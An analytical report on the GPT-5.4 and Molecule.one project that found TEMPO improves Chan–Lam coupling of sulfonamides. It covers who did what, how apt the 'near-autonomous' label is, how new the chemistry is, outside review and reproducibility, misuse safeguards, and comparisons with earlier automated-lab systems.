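OpenAI and Byrski agree that GPT-5.4 wrote and ranked the ideas, Maria turned them into experiments, and people decided which ones to run. The table combines OpenAI's announcement and reasoning summary, Byrski's account to Buntz, and the laboratory procedures in the supporting information. A dash means that none of these sources reports a role.

| Stage | GPT-5.4 | Maria | People |
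|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and prompts | – | – | Set the goal and wrote the prompts |
| Literature review | Searched for and compared earlier studies | – | Checked novelty with tools such as CAS SciFinder |
| Proposals | Wrote thousands | – | Redirected the TEMPO proposal twice |
| Ranking | Scored the proposals | – | Wrote the grading prompts |
| Selection | – | – | Read the short lists and chose four proposals |
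| Plate design | Planned ten recipes | Maria AI drew up the detailed plates | Removed DMSO and made smaller corrections |
| Materials | – | Maria Lab's robot dispensed the liquids | Helped prepare reagents and consumables |
| Running the plates | – | Ran 10,080 reactions | Helped with basic laboratory work |
| Analysis | Reanalyzed the results | Maria AI processed the raw data | – |
| Second campaign | Proposed it | Planned the plates and ran them | Probably approved it |
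| Hand-run tests | – | – | Ran all 14 pairs |
| Preprint | – | – | Wrote it |

### Gaps in the accounts

The largest gap in the record of who did what is in plate design. No source specifies whether Maria or a chemist expanded GPT-5.4's ten recipes to 53, adding five oxidants and the base used in the best recipe.

OpenAI does not say which laboratory operations people helped with. At one recipe per plate, the two campaigns filled 105 plates, each of which had to be sealed, moved and filtered. The supporting information from Rzymkowski and colleagues names the robot that moved the liquids and mentions a dispenser for the solids, but not who or what did the rest. Syzov reports Byrski as saying that laboratory work is built around people and that automating it exposes steps nobody had noticed before. Byrski also called AI models the laboratory's intended user. The term "user" fits the TEMPO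 project well, since a user can decide what a laboratory does without being able to run it alone.

People were less involved in the analysis. Molecule.one says on its partnerships page that Maria needs no human analytical chemists, and OpenAI's account does not contradict this. It is unclear who decided to check the best recipe with the slower method.

The timing of the hand-run tests is also uncertain. Byrski places them at the end of the project. In the preprint, the first four pairs come between the two campaigns, and the chemists used the best recipes from the first campaign. They probably ran these reactions before they had results from the second. If so, people may have confirmed the effect by hand before the laboratory ran another 4,992 reactions.

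A chemist who read only the preprint would not know that an AI had taken part. The text mentions neither GPT-5.4 nor Maria, and all 22 authors are people, 19 from Molecule.one and three from OpenAI. Rzymkowski and colleagues write that "we therefore asked" whether mild oxidants could help, and they call TEMPO "a promising candidate", though GPT-5.4 had been much less hopeful about it. Introductions to chemistry papers often present a tidier line of reasoning than the one the researchers followed. Because the preprint leaves out the AI, all the evidence about its role comes from the two companies' announcements, the reasoning summary and interviews.

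### What "near-autonomous" means

OpenAI calls the workflow near-autonomous because chemists "still made important decisions throughout the process". It says they steered the work, exercised judgment, corrected experimental details, helped with materials, and ran the repeat experiments by hand.

Human help with materials does little to reduce the system's autonomy, just as a professor still directs the research when a technician weighs out the reagents. The hand-run repeats were a check on the system, so it made sense for people to do them. Human steering and selection matter more because they determined what the system worked on.

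"Near-autonomous" is a reasonable description given how little instruction people provided. OpenAI's reasoning summary describes each of the two steering prompts in a single sentence, and neither description mentions oxidants or TEMPO. But people also made important decisions, which makes the term harder to defend. They chose the reaction, decided twice which proposals would continue, and picked the four that reached the laboratory.

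OpenAI could show how much that selection mattered by publishing where GPT-5.4 ranked the TEMPO proposal. If it was at the top, the laboratory would probably have tested it without any chemist's help, whereas if it was fortieth, the chemists recognized a proposal that the model had ranked too low. It would also help to know how often the chemists rejected a plan at the final approval, since that step was close to a formality if they never did.

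OpenAI describes the chemists' selection of proposals, review of plans and control of the laboratory as a safeguard against misuse of chemistry. An approval step therefore does not prove that the system would have failed without it.

OpenAI's announcement also uses "near-autonomous" inconsistently. The headline describes "a near-autonomous AI chemist", while the text applies the adjective to a workflow that included human chemists. Ahmed El-Kishky, an OpenAI researcher and co-author of the preprint, told Buntz that the model was paired with "expert chemists", among other things. Both companies benefit when readers think the AI itself was near-autonomous. Byrski told XYZ that the project was "a demonstration of our capabilities" and that Molecule.one could sell the underlying "engine" to other companies.

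Molecule.one also used the term "near-autonomous" for its later project with Google DeepMind, according to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, although chemists had to find the fault that had ruined almost all the early experiments. The company evidently uses the term even when people have to rescue a project. The term overstates the autonomy of the TEMPO project as a whole, but it fairly describes the part from the approved plan to the proposal for a second campaign, provided that Maria, not a chemist, made most of the unexplained changes to the recipes.

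### Which human decisions mattered

The choice of Chan–Lam coupling was essential, because GPT-5.4 would have had no reason to propose TEMPO for that reaction if the chemists had put a different one in the prompt.

The chemists' decision after phase 1 to prompt GPT-5.4 for another round, rather than send its plan to the laboratory, was nearly as important. The plan had no added oxidant, so testing it would have revealed nothing about TEMPO. GPT-5.4 came up with oxidants on its own, but it needed the extra round to do so.

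The same thing happened after phase 2, when the plan tested six oxidants but not TEMPO. GPT-5.4 added TEMPO only in the revision that the chemists requested. The result depended on that request but not, as far as the summary shows, on any chemist's insight about TEMPO. The request may have mattered less than it seems, though, because whoever added five more oxidants to the plates might have added TEMPO too.

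The chemists could also have rejected the final proposal because of TEMPO's reputation for stopping reactions. According to OpenAI, they found the suggestion "both surprising and interesting". The laboratory would not have tested it in this project without their interest.

Removing DMSO was probably not essential, because TEMPO might have worked in it too. The unexplained changes to the copper, base, solvent and TEMPO dose may have mattered more.

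The first campaign already contains data that would help show how much those changes mattered. It includes three pairs of recipes that are identical except for TEMPO:

| Base | Main solvent | Copper (mol%) | TEMPO (mol%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,6-Lutidine | Dioxane | 10 | 0 or 100 |
| Cesium fluoride | Dioxane | 40 | 0 or 100 |
| Potassium carbonate | Diglyme | 10 | 0 or 100 |

Rzymkowski and colleagues have published a mean yield from the first campaign for only one of these six recipes, the one with TEMPO, potassium carbonate and diglyme. If TEMPO helped only with that base and solvent, whoever chose the combination deserves a large share of the credit, but if it helped in all three pairs, the choice mattered little. Molecule.one could settle this by releasing the other five mean yields.

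Without approval for the second campaign, the chemists would still have known that TEMPO helped, but they would not have had the better recipe, the trend with dose or the cheaper substitute.

### Engineered serendipity

Jastrzębski's view that a smaller program would have dropped TEMPO is part of his broader argument about "engineered serendipity". TEMPO looked doubtful in GPT-5.4's assessment, but the laboratory could run enough reactions in parallel to test it alongside likelier ideas. He expects the same elsewhere in science. Researchers have had to choose a handful of hypotheses carefully because experiments were scarce and expensive, and cheap experiments would let them try hundreds at once.

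The laboratory's speed makes it practical to test ideas that will probably fail. Testing one recipe on all 96 pairs takes one plate, or 0.8% of the 12,000 reactions a week that Molecule.one reported in 2025. A chemist running three reactions a day would need 32 working days, and few would spend that long on an additive they expected to fail. The laboratory could test 50 such recipes in under three days, and a single success might justify testing them all.

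Finding TEMPO may not have required a laboratory of this size. GPT-5.4's plans were limited to ten recipes because they called for testing each one on 500 substrate pairs. The laboratory actually used 96 pairs, and testing ten recipes on those would have taken 960 reactions. A smaller laboratory could have kept TEMPO in the plan by testing each recipe on fewer substrate pairs.

The most informative part of the first campaign was a set of just seven of its 53 recipes, which had the same copper level, potassium carbonate and diglyme, and differed only in the oxidant and its dose. One had no added oxidant, and the others had TEMPO, NMO, benzoquinone, tert-butyl peroxide, hydrogen peroxide or Dess–Martin periodinane. These seven took 672 reactions, which many laboratories that run plates could manage. But nobody knew beforehand that they would be the useful ones, so the campaign tested the other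 46 recipes as well.

The range of molecules probably mattered more than the total number of reactions. In the hand-run tests, phenylboronic acid, the simplest aromatic boronic acid, gave slightly less product with TEMPO than with extra copper. A chemist who tried only that comparison would have had little reason to pursue TEMPO. Even 12 pairs might not have been enough, because at the hit rates of the first campaign, TEMPO would have raised the number of useful couplings from about one to about three, a difference that is easy to mistake for chance.

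Calling the result "serendipity" also gives the plan slightly too little credit, because GPT-5.4 had considered in advance what a higher yield with TEMPO would mean, though it did not predict one. The drop in oxidative deboronation was closer to a lucky find.

Testing many unlikely ideas also produces more false successes, so this strategy only works if the laboratory repeats its experiments, as it did here in the second campaign and the hand-run tests.

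### Credit for the model and the screen

A skeptic could give most of the credit to the screen. GPT-5.4 included TEMPO in a list of oxidants but didn't predict that it would work best, which was found by running the screen. Lam's group had used TEMPO in Chan–Lam coupling in 2001, so a chemist asked to list ten oxidants might well have included it. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, Coley (2026) argues that AI has sped up the design of molecules but that the bottleneck to practical impact "is not a lack of ideas". He was writing about the search for new molecules, but the same could be true of reaction conditions.

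The best evidence for GPT-5.4's contribution comes from comparing its work with a large screen designed by people. Gandhi and colleagues studied the same coupling in a main screen with capacity for about 9,200 wells, counting repeats. Every plate relied on air as the oxidant, so more plates of that design would never have revealed the effect of TEMPO. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they were looking for generally useful conditions and data to train a predictive model, and GPT-5.4 could read their results and look for what they had left out. Still, GPT-5.4 deserves credit for suggesting added oxidants, which a strong team with a large screen had not tested, although it took a later screen to show that TEMPO worked.

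OpenAI says that experiments proved two of the three other proposals tested in the laboratory and disproved the third. With the TEMPO proposal, that would make three successes out of four, an impressive record that might strengthen the case for the model, especially if the other ideas were as specific. But OpenAI has not said what those proposals were or what it counted as proof, and it was still analyzing the results when it announced the TEMPO work. Chemists had also picked the four from thousands, so the record partly reflects their judgment.

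A conventional additive screen would test whether the work needed a hypothesis. A laboratory could take the recipe without an oxidant and add 48 common reagents one at a time, chosen for variety rather than expected effect. Testing them on 96 pairs would take 4,608 reactions, fewer than either campaign. If TEMPO was among the reagents and stood out, the model's main contribution would have been to pick a reaction worth screening. If several other additives did better, the focus on oxidants would look like a limitation.

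To compare the model with human planners, researchers could give several chemists the same prompts, papers and limit of ten recipes, then count how many chose primary sulfonamides, how many varied the oxidant and how many included TEMPO. This would need no laboratory time. The comparison would no longer be fair for this reaction, because chemists can now read the results, but a future project could collect the human plans before its first experiment.

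As a third comparison, OpenAI could count how many of GPT-5.4's thousands of proposals for Chan–Lam coupling included an added oxidant, and how many named TEMPO. It presumably still has the files. If many did, the model produces this idea reliably, but if only one did, the ranking and the chemists' selection deserve more of the credit.

### What three months says about speed

The project took 92 days, from the first prompt on March 4 to the outside review on June 4. Jastrzębski says the same three months ran from the initial idea to a completed preprint. Byrski dates the breakthrough to around the middle of May, which left less than three weeks for the remaining work. If he meant the first campaign's result, the second campaign and most of the writing had to fit into that time. Neither company has given dates for the three phases of proposal writing or for either campaign.

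The reactions accounted for little of the 92 days, since the laboratory could run both campaigns in about six days. The other 12 weeks or so went to work such as writing and choosing proposals, preparing materials, testing the other three ideas, repeating reactions by hand and drafting the paper.

OpenAI says that 10,080 reactions are more than a chemist running three every day would complete in a decade. That is slightly wrong, because three a day for ten years is about 10,950, but it is true if the chemist takes weekends off. A fairer comparison would be with a human team using the same robots, since nobody would test an additive by running 10,080 reactions by hand. No one has timed such a team on this problem. Jastrzębski's claim that AI and parallel experiments "compressed the loop" may well be right, but no one has measured how much time they saved.

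The three months also don't include the years Molecule.one spent building its laboratory and analysis software, or the time needed for independent replication and any study of the mechanism. They cover the first of four proposals to reach a preprint, which was probably quicker than average.

Even with those limits, three months is a short time to go from an open-ended question to two large campaigns, hand-run tests and a draft paper. Molecule.one's later project with Google DeepMind was faster than TEMPO, taking 31 days to develop and confirm a new process.

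## Announcement, expert review and reception

The two companies shared the TEMPO results with outside chemists on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI announced them on June 17. It presented the work as the latest in a series of scientific results from its models, following others in mathematics, physics and biology. According to OpenAI's post on X, as copied by a user of the technology forum Hacker News, the three months consisted of about two and a half months of research and half a month in which chemists wrote it up. By that account, the experiments, probably including the second campaign, were over by around the middle of May.

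### The four reviewers

Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint before the announcement. OpenAI names only Tim Cernak, who teaches medicinal chemistry at the University of Michigan. In the preprint, Rzymkowski and colleagues thank Cernak, Mikołaj Chromiński, Abigail Doyle and Patrick Lam for comments. These four are almost certainly the reviewers.

Lam and Doyle knew the subject unusually well. Lam co-discovered the reaction, and in 2001 his group published a version that uses TEMPO. Doyle led the 2025 sulfonamide study that supplied the baseline conditions. The preprint's case for novelty depends partly on its statement that TEMPO only occasionally worked better than oxygen in Lam's study, and Lam could have corrected that if it was wrong. Both had a small stake in the outcome, because a success draws attention to Lam's reaction and Doyle's study.

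The review was still weaker than a journal's, because the authors' side sent out the preprint and no independent editor weighed the replies. Only Cernak's comment is public. For the other three opinions, readers depend on the two companies, whose accounts differ in strength. According to OpenAI, the assessments supported its view that the result was "novel and worth sharing". Byrski told Buntz that the reviewers had confirmed that it "meets the novelty criteria for publication". Jastrzębski writes that they found it "impactful and novel". His version claims the most, since a reviewer can think a result new enough to publish without expecting it to have much impact.

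Cernak called the work "a powerful demonstration" of what high-throughput experimentation and AI can do together. He praised its "exceptionally mild conditions", practical oxidant and "nicely general substrate scope". The conditions are mild in that they use a weak base and air, whereas the best recipe from Doyle's group needed a strong base and pure oxygen. Both reactions run at 60 °C, while Chan's original reaction ran at room temperature.

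The word "general" is more debatable. TEMPO raised the average yield for most of the starting materials, but even under the best conditions, 60 of the 96 substrate pairs gave yields of 30% or less. Rzymkowski and colleagues themselves describe the conditions as "strongly substrate-dependent".

The published preprint also contains errors that a journal would probably have caught. The doses it gives for Selectfluor in the first campaign and for TEMPO in ten of the hand-run tests differ from those in its supporting information. Its reference list gives the same DOI for two different papers from 1998. These errors do not affect the main result, but they suggest that nobody compared the documents line by line.

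### How new the chemistry is

Chemists had used TEMPO in Chan–Lam coupling before. The new contributions are the broad test across many molecules and the evidence that TEMPO helps primary sulfonamides. Byrski accurately told Buntz that the use of TEMPO in this reaction was "underexplored and for the first time broadly tested here". Jastrzębski overstates the novelty when he writes that chemists "had not considered" TEMPO as a systematic way to raise yields, since Lam's group had already offered TEMPO in air as one of its two general catalytic systems.

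Rzymkowski and colleagues state their central claim more broadly in a heading, "First Report of TEMPO-Assisted Sulfonamide Coupling", than in the text below it. There they write only that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously shown that TEMPO improves the coupling of primary sulfonamides compared with air alone. The narrower claim is safer because Lam's group probably tried a few sulfonamides in 2001. If any of those reactions contained TEMPO, the heading is wrong, but the narrower claim may still be right. Lam is most likely to know, but his comments are not public.

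Molecule.one looked for precedents with CAS SciFinder, a standard database of the chemical literature. Such a search is more likely to find papers about TEMPO than a single line in a table of failed conditions. At least two groups had tried TEMPO in other Chan–Lam couplings without making it the subject of a paper, and drug companies may have tried it on sulfonamides without publishing anything. The claim of novelty is therefore about published knowledge, the usual standard for a journal.

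The drop in oxidative deboronation could turn out to be the more original finding, because that side reaction also affects other Chan–Lam couplings. Rzymkowski and colleagues call this a "previously unreported role for TEMPO" in their list of contributions, but a "previously underexplored role" in their conclusions. The second wording is better for now, since the drop may occur simply because more of the boronic acid goes into the product, leaving less to turn into phenol.

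They also claim the largest high-throughput screen of Chan–Lam coupling to date. This is true if one counts different combinations of molecules and recipes. Molecule.one tested more than 9,700, while Gandhi and colleagues in Doyle's group tested 3,904. But Doyle's group ran most of its reactions three times, so the two projects filled roughly the same number of wells.

Cernak's comment refers to "this new reaction", while OpenAI more accurately describes the project as improving a known one. The idea is a modest step, since any specialist could have added TEMPO to a sulfonamide coupling at any time since 2001. But as far as anyone has shown, nobody published the result in the following 25 years, and that gap counts in the idea's favor because the reaction is popular and TEMPO is a common reagent.

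### Press and forum reactions

Most of the early coverage repeated the announcement. In *GPT发AI原创新成果了* ("GPT has produced original AI research"), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 听雨 (2026) wrote that the suggestion of TEMPO had shocked human chemists. OpenAI had said only that they found it "both surprising and interesting". 听雨 also repeated Jastrzębski's claim that this was a first for AI in organic chemistry, but stressed that people still had to monitor this kind of work and that their judgment was indispensable.

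Some of OpenAI's wording could make the results seem better than they were. In the announcement's subtitle, OpenAI says that TEMPO improved yields for "over 80% of tested substrates". The figure refers to averages for each starting material, but a reader could easily take it to mean that more than 80% of the reactions improved. OpenAI also calls the 14 hand-run pairs "representative", although the chemists had picked the first four for their relatively high yields with TEMPO.

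The most pointed criticism came from anonymous Hacker News users. One, who claimed to be a former chemist, described the project as high-throughput screening with an AI engine to map out the variables. This user wrote that chemists had done the same around 1990, except that a trained chemist chose what to vary, and that "claiming AI can now do this isn't all that impressive." Another user found it hard to see what the project had gained over ordinary high-throughput experimentation guided by machine learning.

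Jastrzębski's later essay doesn't mention these comments but partly answers them. In ordinary machine-learning screens, people list the options and the software chooses among them, but GPT-5.4 had no "fixed menu", so it put oxidants on the list itself.

The former chemist's objection is still reasonable, because the screen, not GPT-5.4, singled out TEMPO, and nobody has compared the model's choice of variables with a trained chemist's. Jastrzębski's answer shows that the model did a different job from older software, but it doesn't show that the model did that job better than a person would.

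A third user said that nobody could judge the achievement without knowing its cost compared with the alternatives. Neither company has said what the project cost. The total would include generating GPT-5.4's thousands of proposals, the chemists' time, a share of the laboratory and the chemicals.

Another commenter, who had followed high-throughput screening since its early days, was more sympathetic. The method had always produced more data than one person could examine before the next run, and this user had long expected to need AI to make full use of it. The user also wanted an AI to be completely reliable before it replaced a person who is right 98% or 99% of the time. The TEMPO project didn't need GPT-5.4 to be that reliable. It could tolerate the model being wrong about most oxidants, since the laboratory tested the model's ideas and chemists repeated the important reactions.

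Several people objected to the phrase "AI chemist". One called it too anthropomorphic and preferred "model", "agent" or "system". Another pointed out that Anthropic had used a similar phrase for its own work.

No chemist unconnected to the project appears to have published a detailed assessment by December 2026. Derek Lowe, who writes the drug-discovery blog *In the Pipeline*, does not appear to have commented. Cernak's appears to be the only public judgment from a named outside expert, and he gave it at the companies' invitation.

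### Publication, replication and use

The TEMPO study does not appear to have been published in a journal, and Molecule.one's homepage listed no journal version on December 4, 2026. Six months is not a long time for a chemistry paper to go through review, so the lack of a journal version is weak evidence about the study's quality. But the preprint is on OpenAI's own website, whereas Molecule.one's later paper with Google DeepMind is on ChemRxiv, a public chemistry preprint server that keeps dated versions, so readers can see what the authors corrected and when.

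Molecule.one has presented the result mostly at conferences. It had talks scheduled in Gothenburg, Amsterdam and Warsaw in November 2026, and another will follow in San Diego in early 2027. Judging by their titles, the talks are more about automated discovery than about how to couple sulfonamides.

No outside laboratory appears to have published a replication. OpenAI called the "stronger test" whether other laboratories can replicate the work and whether chemists find the method useful on a wider range of molecules. In June it listed both among the next steps, along with studying how TEMPO works and mapping where it fails. As of early December, neither company appears to have published results on any of them.

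There is also no evidence of industrial use. Byrski told Buntz that the finding was "immediately usable in discovery", which is plausible for small amounts. In the first of the hand-run pairs, TEMPO raised the yield from 10% to 33%, giving about 25 mg of product instead of 7 mg. Many early biological tests need only a few milligrams, so a chemist may accept losing two-thirds of the sulfonamide. TEMPO is also easy to try, because it means adding one more solid to the vial.

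His second claim, that the method is a strong starting point for process development, needs more evidence. OpenAI says the project did not establish whether the method works under manufacturing conditions. Drug companies often keep their recipes private for years, so some may already be using TEMPO this way, but none has said so publicly.

### What outsiders can check

Byrski told Buntz that the protocols, tables of conditions and hand-run experiments were public. The raw screening data are not public, and Rzymkowski and colleagues offer the yield calculation only in confidence. The table shows how these restrictions affect different kinds of checks.

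| Check | Public | Withheld or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a plate | Molecules, amounts, equipment, all 105 recipes | Nothing essential |
| Recalculate the estimated yields | How the laboratory measured the signals | The signals, predicted absorption and yield calculation |
| See which pairs TEMPO helped in the screen | Averages for each starting material | Individual yields with and without TEMPO under the best conditions |
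| Confirm the products made by hand | Yields and spectra for four | Yields and spectra for ten |
| Trace GPT-5.4's reasoning | A rewritten summary | The original text, full prompts and rankings |

The easiest way to check the results is to run the reactions again. The starting materials came from commercial suppliers, and the robot is a common model. Repeating the main comparison takes 192 reactions on two plates, one with TEMPO and one without. One instrument could analyze them in about ten hours using the three-minute method in the supporting information. A laboratory without a robot could repeat the 14 pairs that were run by hand, although it would have to choose between the two published TEMPO doses for the last ten.

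Such a laboratory could find out whether TEMPO helps without the confidential method, by comparing the two signals for each pair. To check the mean of 25.2% or the hit rate of 37.5%, it would also need to know how strongly each product absorbs. Making pure samples of all 96 products would be a lot of work, but a dozen would show roughly how far off Molecule.one's estimates tend to be.

Other checks require the company's data. Four recipes and 70 substrate pairs appear in both campaigns, so the laboratory ran 280 reactions twice, apparently without treating them as a test of repeatability. Comparing the two sets would show how much a reaction's estimated yield varies between runs. The table for the second campaign also lists one recipe with cesium fluoride twice. Either one of the rows contains a mistake or the laboratory repeated another 96 reactions.

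The supporting information includes one grid of yields for individual pairs, which compares TEMPO with 4-hydroxy-TEMPO across 192 reactions, about 2% of the total. The grid has no control without an oxidant, so readers can't tell from it which pairs TEMPO improved. Rzymkowski and colleagues list "the largest Chan–Lam high-throughput screening dataset" among their contributions, but other chemists can't use most of it to look for patterns or train their own models.

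The offer to share the yield method privately helps a reviewer or partner, but anyone who accepts it may be unable to publish what they find. It is not known whether any of the four reviewers asked to see the method.

Another laboratory can test the chemistry without trusting either company, but it can't check the summary of GPT-5.4's reasoning by rerunning the project to see whether the model would arrive at TEMPO again. It would need the full prompts, the harness and the grading instructions. OpenAI has published only the general form of the prompts and one-sentence descriptions of what the chemists told the model between phases.

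### The other three proposals

The laboratory tested three more of GPT-5.4's proposals during the same three months. OpenAI reports that experiments proved OAI-M1-02 and OAI-M1-04 and disproved OAI-M1-01. It does not describe them, so readers can't tell how ambitious the proposals were or which reactions they concerned.

"Proven" could mean that the laboratory saw the predicted effect on one plate, or that it repeated the effect across many molecules, as it did with TEMPO. OpenAI mentions hand-run tests only for the TEMPO proposal. It gives no reaction counts for the other proposals, as all 10,080 reactions were for TEMPO. Until the companies publish more, "supported in the company's own screen" is a safer description than "proven".

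Neither company appears to have published anything more on these proposals since June, and Molecule.one's homepage listed no paper about them in early December. Molecule.one's next published discovery came from its separate project with Google DeepMind, described in *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*.

The failed proposal, OAI-M1-01, would also be worth publishing, especially for a company that built its laboratory partly because chemists rarely report failures. A detailed account would show what kind of mistake by GPT-5.4 can pass both the model's own ranking and the chemists' review.

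### Safeguards against misuse

A system that designs and runs chemical reactions could in principle help someone make harmful substances. OpenAI says it therefore limited the project to a legitimate problem in medicinal chemistry. The experiments involved no toxins or chemical weapons, and nobody asked the model to design a harmful compound.

The project had three further safeguards. GPT-5.4 had already gone through "relevant evaluations" with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had designed the system to refuse requests aimed at harmful uses. Chemists chose which proposals to test in the laboratory, reviewed the experimental plans and kept control of the equipment.

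The chemists' control is the easiest of these to assess. The two campaigns used 105 recipes but only 23 different sulfonamides and boronic acids, all purchased. A chemist could read the whole list in an afternoon and spot anything out of place. The TEMPO project did not let a model order new materials or change its plans between plates without approval, which would have made review harder.

Less information is available about the model itself. OpenAI does not say what the UK institute tested or found. It refers to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, including chemical and biological ones. However, the announcement does not give GPT-5.4's rating under that framework or say whether anyone tested the refusals with the laboratory connected.

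OpenAI warns readers not to take the results as evidence that the system can help with harmful applications, because the project "did not test or demonstrate that", but for the same reason the results don't show that it can't. The safeguards also depended on who was running the laboratory. OpenAI's account covers only the experiments that Molecule.one's chemists approved, and Molecule.one now licenses Maria to drug companies, manufacturers and other AI developers.

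## Earlier and later AI systems that ran experiments

听雨 reports that Jastrzębski described the TEMPO result as the first near-autonomous AI discovery in organic chemistry. In his later essay, Jastrzębski writes that the project stood out because the system had a very open-ended goal and worked largely on its own, because the discovery was new, useful and publishable, and because the whole process took three months. Other AI systems had already done parts of this.

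Four questions help to compare these systems: who chose the problem, who decided what to vary, who ran the experiments, and whether the finding was new and confirmed. Systems called "autonomous" can differ greatly on these questions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that a robot following a person's script handles real samples but decides nothing, while an optimization program may choose every experiment and leave people to run them all. They also warn that a system can run more experiments without producing better evidence for its claims.

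### Robots before language models

Machines chose experiments long before GPT-5.4. Xu and colleagues describe Eve, a "robot scientist" that screened compounds for possible drugs, retested the promising ones and learned how a compound's structure affected its activity. ARES grew carbon nanotubes and learned which conditions gave a desired growth rate. The Artificial Chemist adjusted the recipe for light-emitting nanocrystals. People set the goals for all three systems.

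In 2018, eight years before the TEMPO project, Leroy Cronin's group in Glasgow reported a closer precedent in organic chemistry. Its robot mixed reagents and measured whether they had reacted, and a machine-learning program used the results to predict which untested mixtures would react. A chemist followed up the predictions by hand and found four new reactions. People had chosen the reagents, and the program could not explain its predictions in chemical terms.

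### Coscientist and A-Lab

Coscientist, which chemists at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2023, was one of the first systems to connect a language model to laboratory equipment. It could search for information about compounds, read equipment manuals, write the code to run an experiment and analyze the data, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In one test, several language models had to plan syntheses of common substances such as aspirin and ibuprofen. In another, Coscientist planned two well-known palladium couplings, Suzuki and Sonogashira, and ran them with a liquid-handling robot.

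Coscientist showed that a language model could get from a written request to a physical reaction. It ran known reactions, a sensible choice because chemists could easily tell whether its plans were right, but it did not add a new reaction or improve an old one. Tie, Zhou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of AI Scientists*, call it a milestone in laboratory automation.

ChemCrow, another language-model system from 2023, came closer to a discovery. It planned several syntheses that a robot carried out. It also helped chemists find a new light-absorbing molecule, though people set the target and made the molecule. The TEMPO project therefore can't be the first in which a language model contributed to a new finding in organic chemistry.

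A-Lab, also from 2023, made inorganic materials. Researchers in Berkeley and at Google DeepMind gave the system 57 materials to make, and it succeeded with 36, Syzov reports. The team originally announced 41 successes from 58 targets. People chose the targets with the help of computer predictions, and the system planned the recipes, ran them and revised those that failed.

The main dispute was whether the materials were new. In 2024, chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop argued that none were. The predictions had assumed that each element occupies its own set of positions in the crystal. In many real materials, two elements share the same positions at random, and the two arrangements can be hard to tell apart with the X-ray method A-Lab used. The critics concluded that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials of this mixed type.

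The objection to A-Lab concerns what the team concluded from the measurements, so it would stand even if the robots had worked perfectly. The TEMPO project is less likely to have this problem. Molecule.one knew in advance what product each coupling should give, and its claim of novelty is about an additive's effect on a known type of reaction, so it doesn't depend on whether the products were new.

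### GPT-5 and the cost of making proteins

OpenAI had connected a model to an automated laboratory before it worked with Molecule.one. On February 5, 2026, it announced a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. The ingredients are expensive and can be combined in many ways.

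GPT-5 analyzed the data, proposed explanations and designed the next experiments. Ginkgo's machines mixed the liquids, kept them warm, measured the results and returned the data to the model. The test protein was superfolder green fluorescent protein, which glows, so an instrument can estimate how much has formed by measuring its light. Over six months and six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 different mixtures on 580 plates, according to R&D World and *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40%*.

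The best result cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous record, SynBioBeta reports. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the paper from the two companies, also gives a 27% increase in the titer, the amount of protein in each liter. These figures are connected:

cost per gram = cost per liter of mixture ÷ grams of protein per liter

If the mixture cost the same, 27% more protein would lower the cost per gram by only about 21%. If both figures compare the same two recipes, the mixture must also have become about 23% cheaper, so GPT-5 didn't save money just by adding more of the expensive ingredients to get more protein.

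This project went further than the later work on TEMPO in several ways. It had six rounds of experiments instead of two, and more than three times as many reactions. According to the paper, the combined system carried out every step of the cycle, from designing experiments to forming new hypotheses, whereas in the TEMPO work chemists at Molecule.one also corrected the plans and repeated key reactions by hand. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that the loop from a hypothesis to an experiment and back to a revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Six consecutive rounds are much better evidence of such a loop than one successful suggestion.

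GPT-5 had less freedom than GPT-5.4 in choosing the problem. People had picked the process and asked GPT-5 for a lower cost, a single number that measured its progress after each round. GPT-5.4 had to decide which weakness of Chan–Lam coupling to work on and what would count as an improvement.

The protein result is also narrow. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the project's limitations "significant". A mixture tuned to one glowing protein may not be the cheapest for another protein, especially one that folds less easily. The TEMPO screen tested each recipe on 96 pairs of molecules, which better shows where the improvement holds.

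OpenAI's protein work came before the TEMPO project, so TEMPO was not its first case of a language model improving a laboratory process through repeated experiments. Because the protein work was biochemistry, it doesn't contradict a claim about organic chemistry.

### Choosing from a menu

Most earlier work on automated reaction optimization started from a fixed list of options. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025), MacKnight, Regio and colleagues tested how well language models do this kind of optimization. Robert MacKnight and the study's senior author, Gabe Gomes, had worked on Coscientist.

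The team turned six published sets of reaction data, each with 648 to 5,684 measurements, into lookup tables. An optimizer chose a combination of ingredients, received the result from the table and used it to choose the next combination. The tables let the team give different optimizers exactly the same task without running new reactions.

The standard method for comparison was Bayesian optimization. It fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict an outcome, with an uncertainty, for every untested combination. It then picks combinations whose predicted outcomes are good, or uncertain enough to be worth checking, and repeats with the new results. A language model can also use what it learned about chemistry in training, which may include the fact that a certain base usually works poorly in a certain solvent.

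On five of the six sets, the best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimization. Their advantage grew when there were more ingredients to choose and when fewer than 5% of the combinations worked well. They also spread their choices more widely, which normally slows a search when good combinations are rare. MacKnight and colleagues conclude that chemical knowledge helped the models search more effectively. But all the data came from published studies, so a model may also have seen some of the results in training, which would not help it with a new reaction.

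The exception was the Chan–Lam coupling of primary sulfonamides, the reaction that GPT-5.4 later worked on. An optimizer had to raise the yield of the singly arylated product while keeping the yield of the doubly arylated one low, and Bayesian optimization did this better than the language models. The data almost certainly come from the study by Gandhi and colleagues, since the set has the same numbers of boronic acids, copper sources, solvents and bases, and about three measurements per combination.

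The optimizer could only search the table's 1,920 combinations. None contained an added oxidant, so even a perfect optimizer could not have found TEMPO there. GPT-5.4 read similar data and proposed a new ingredient to vary, explained why it might matter, and listed results that would count against the idea.

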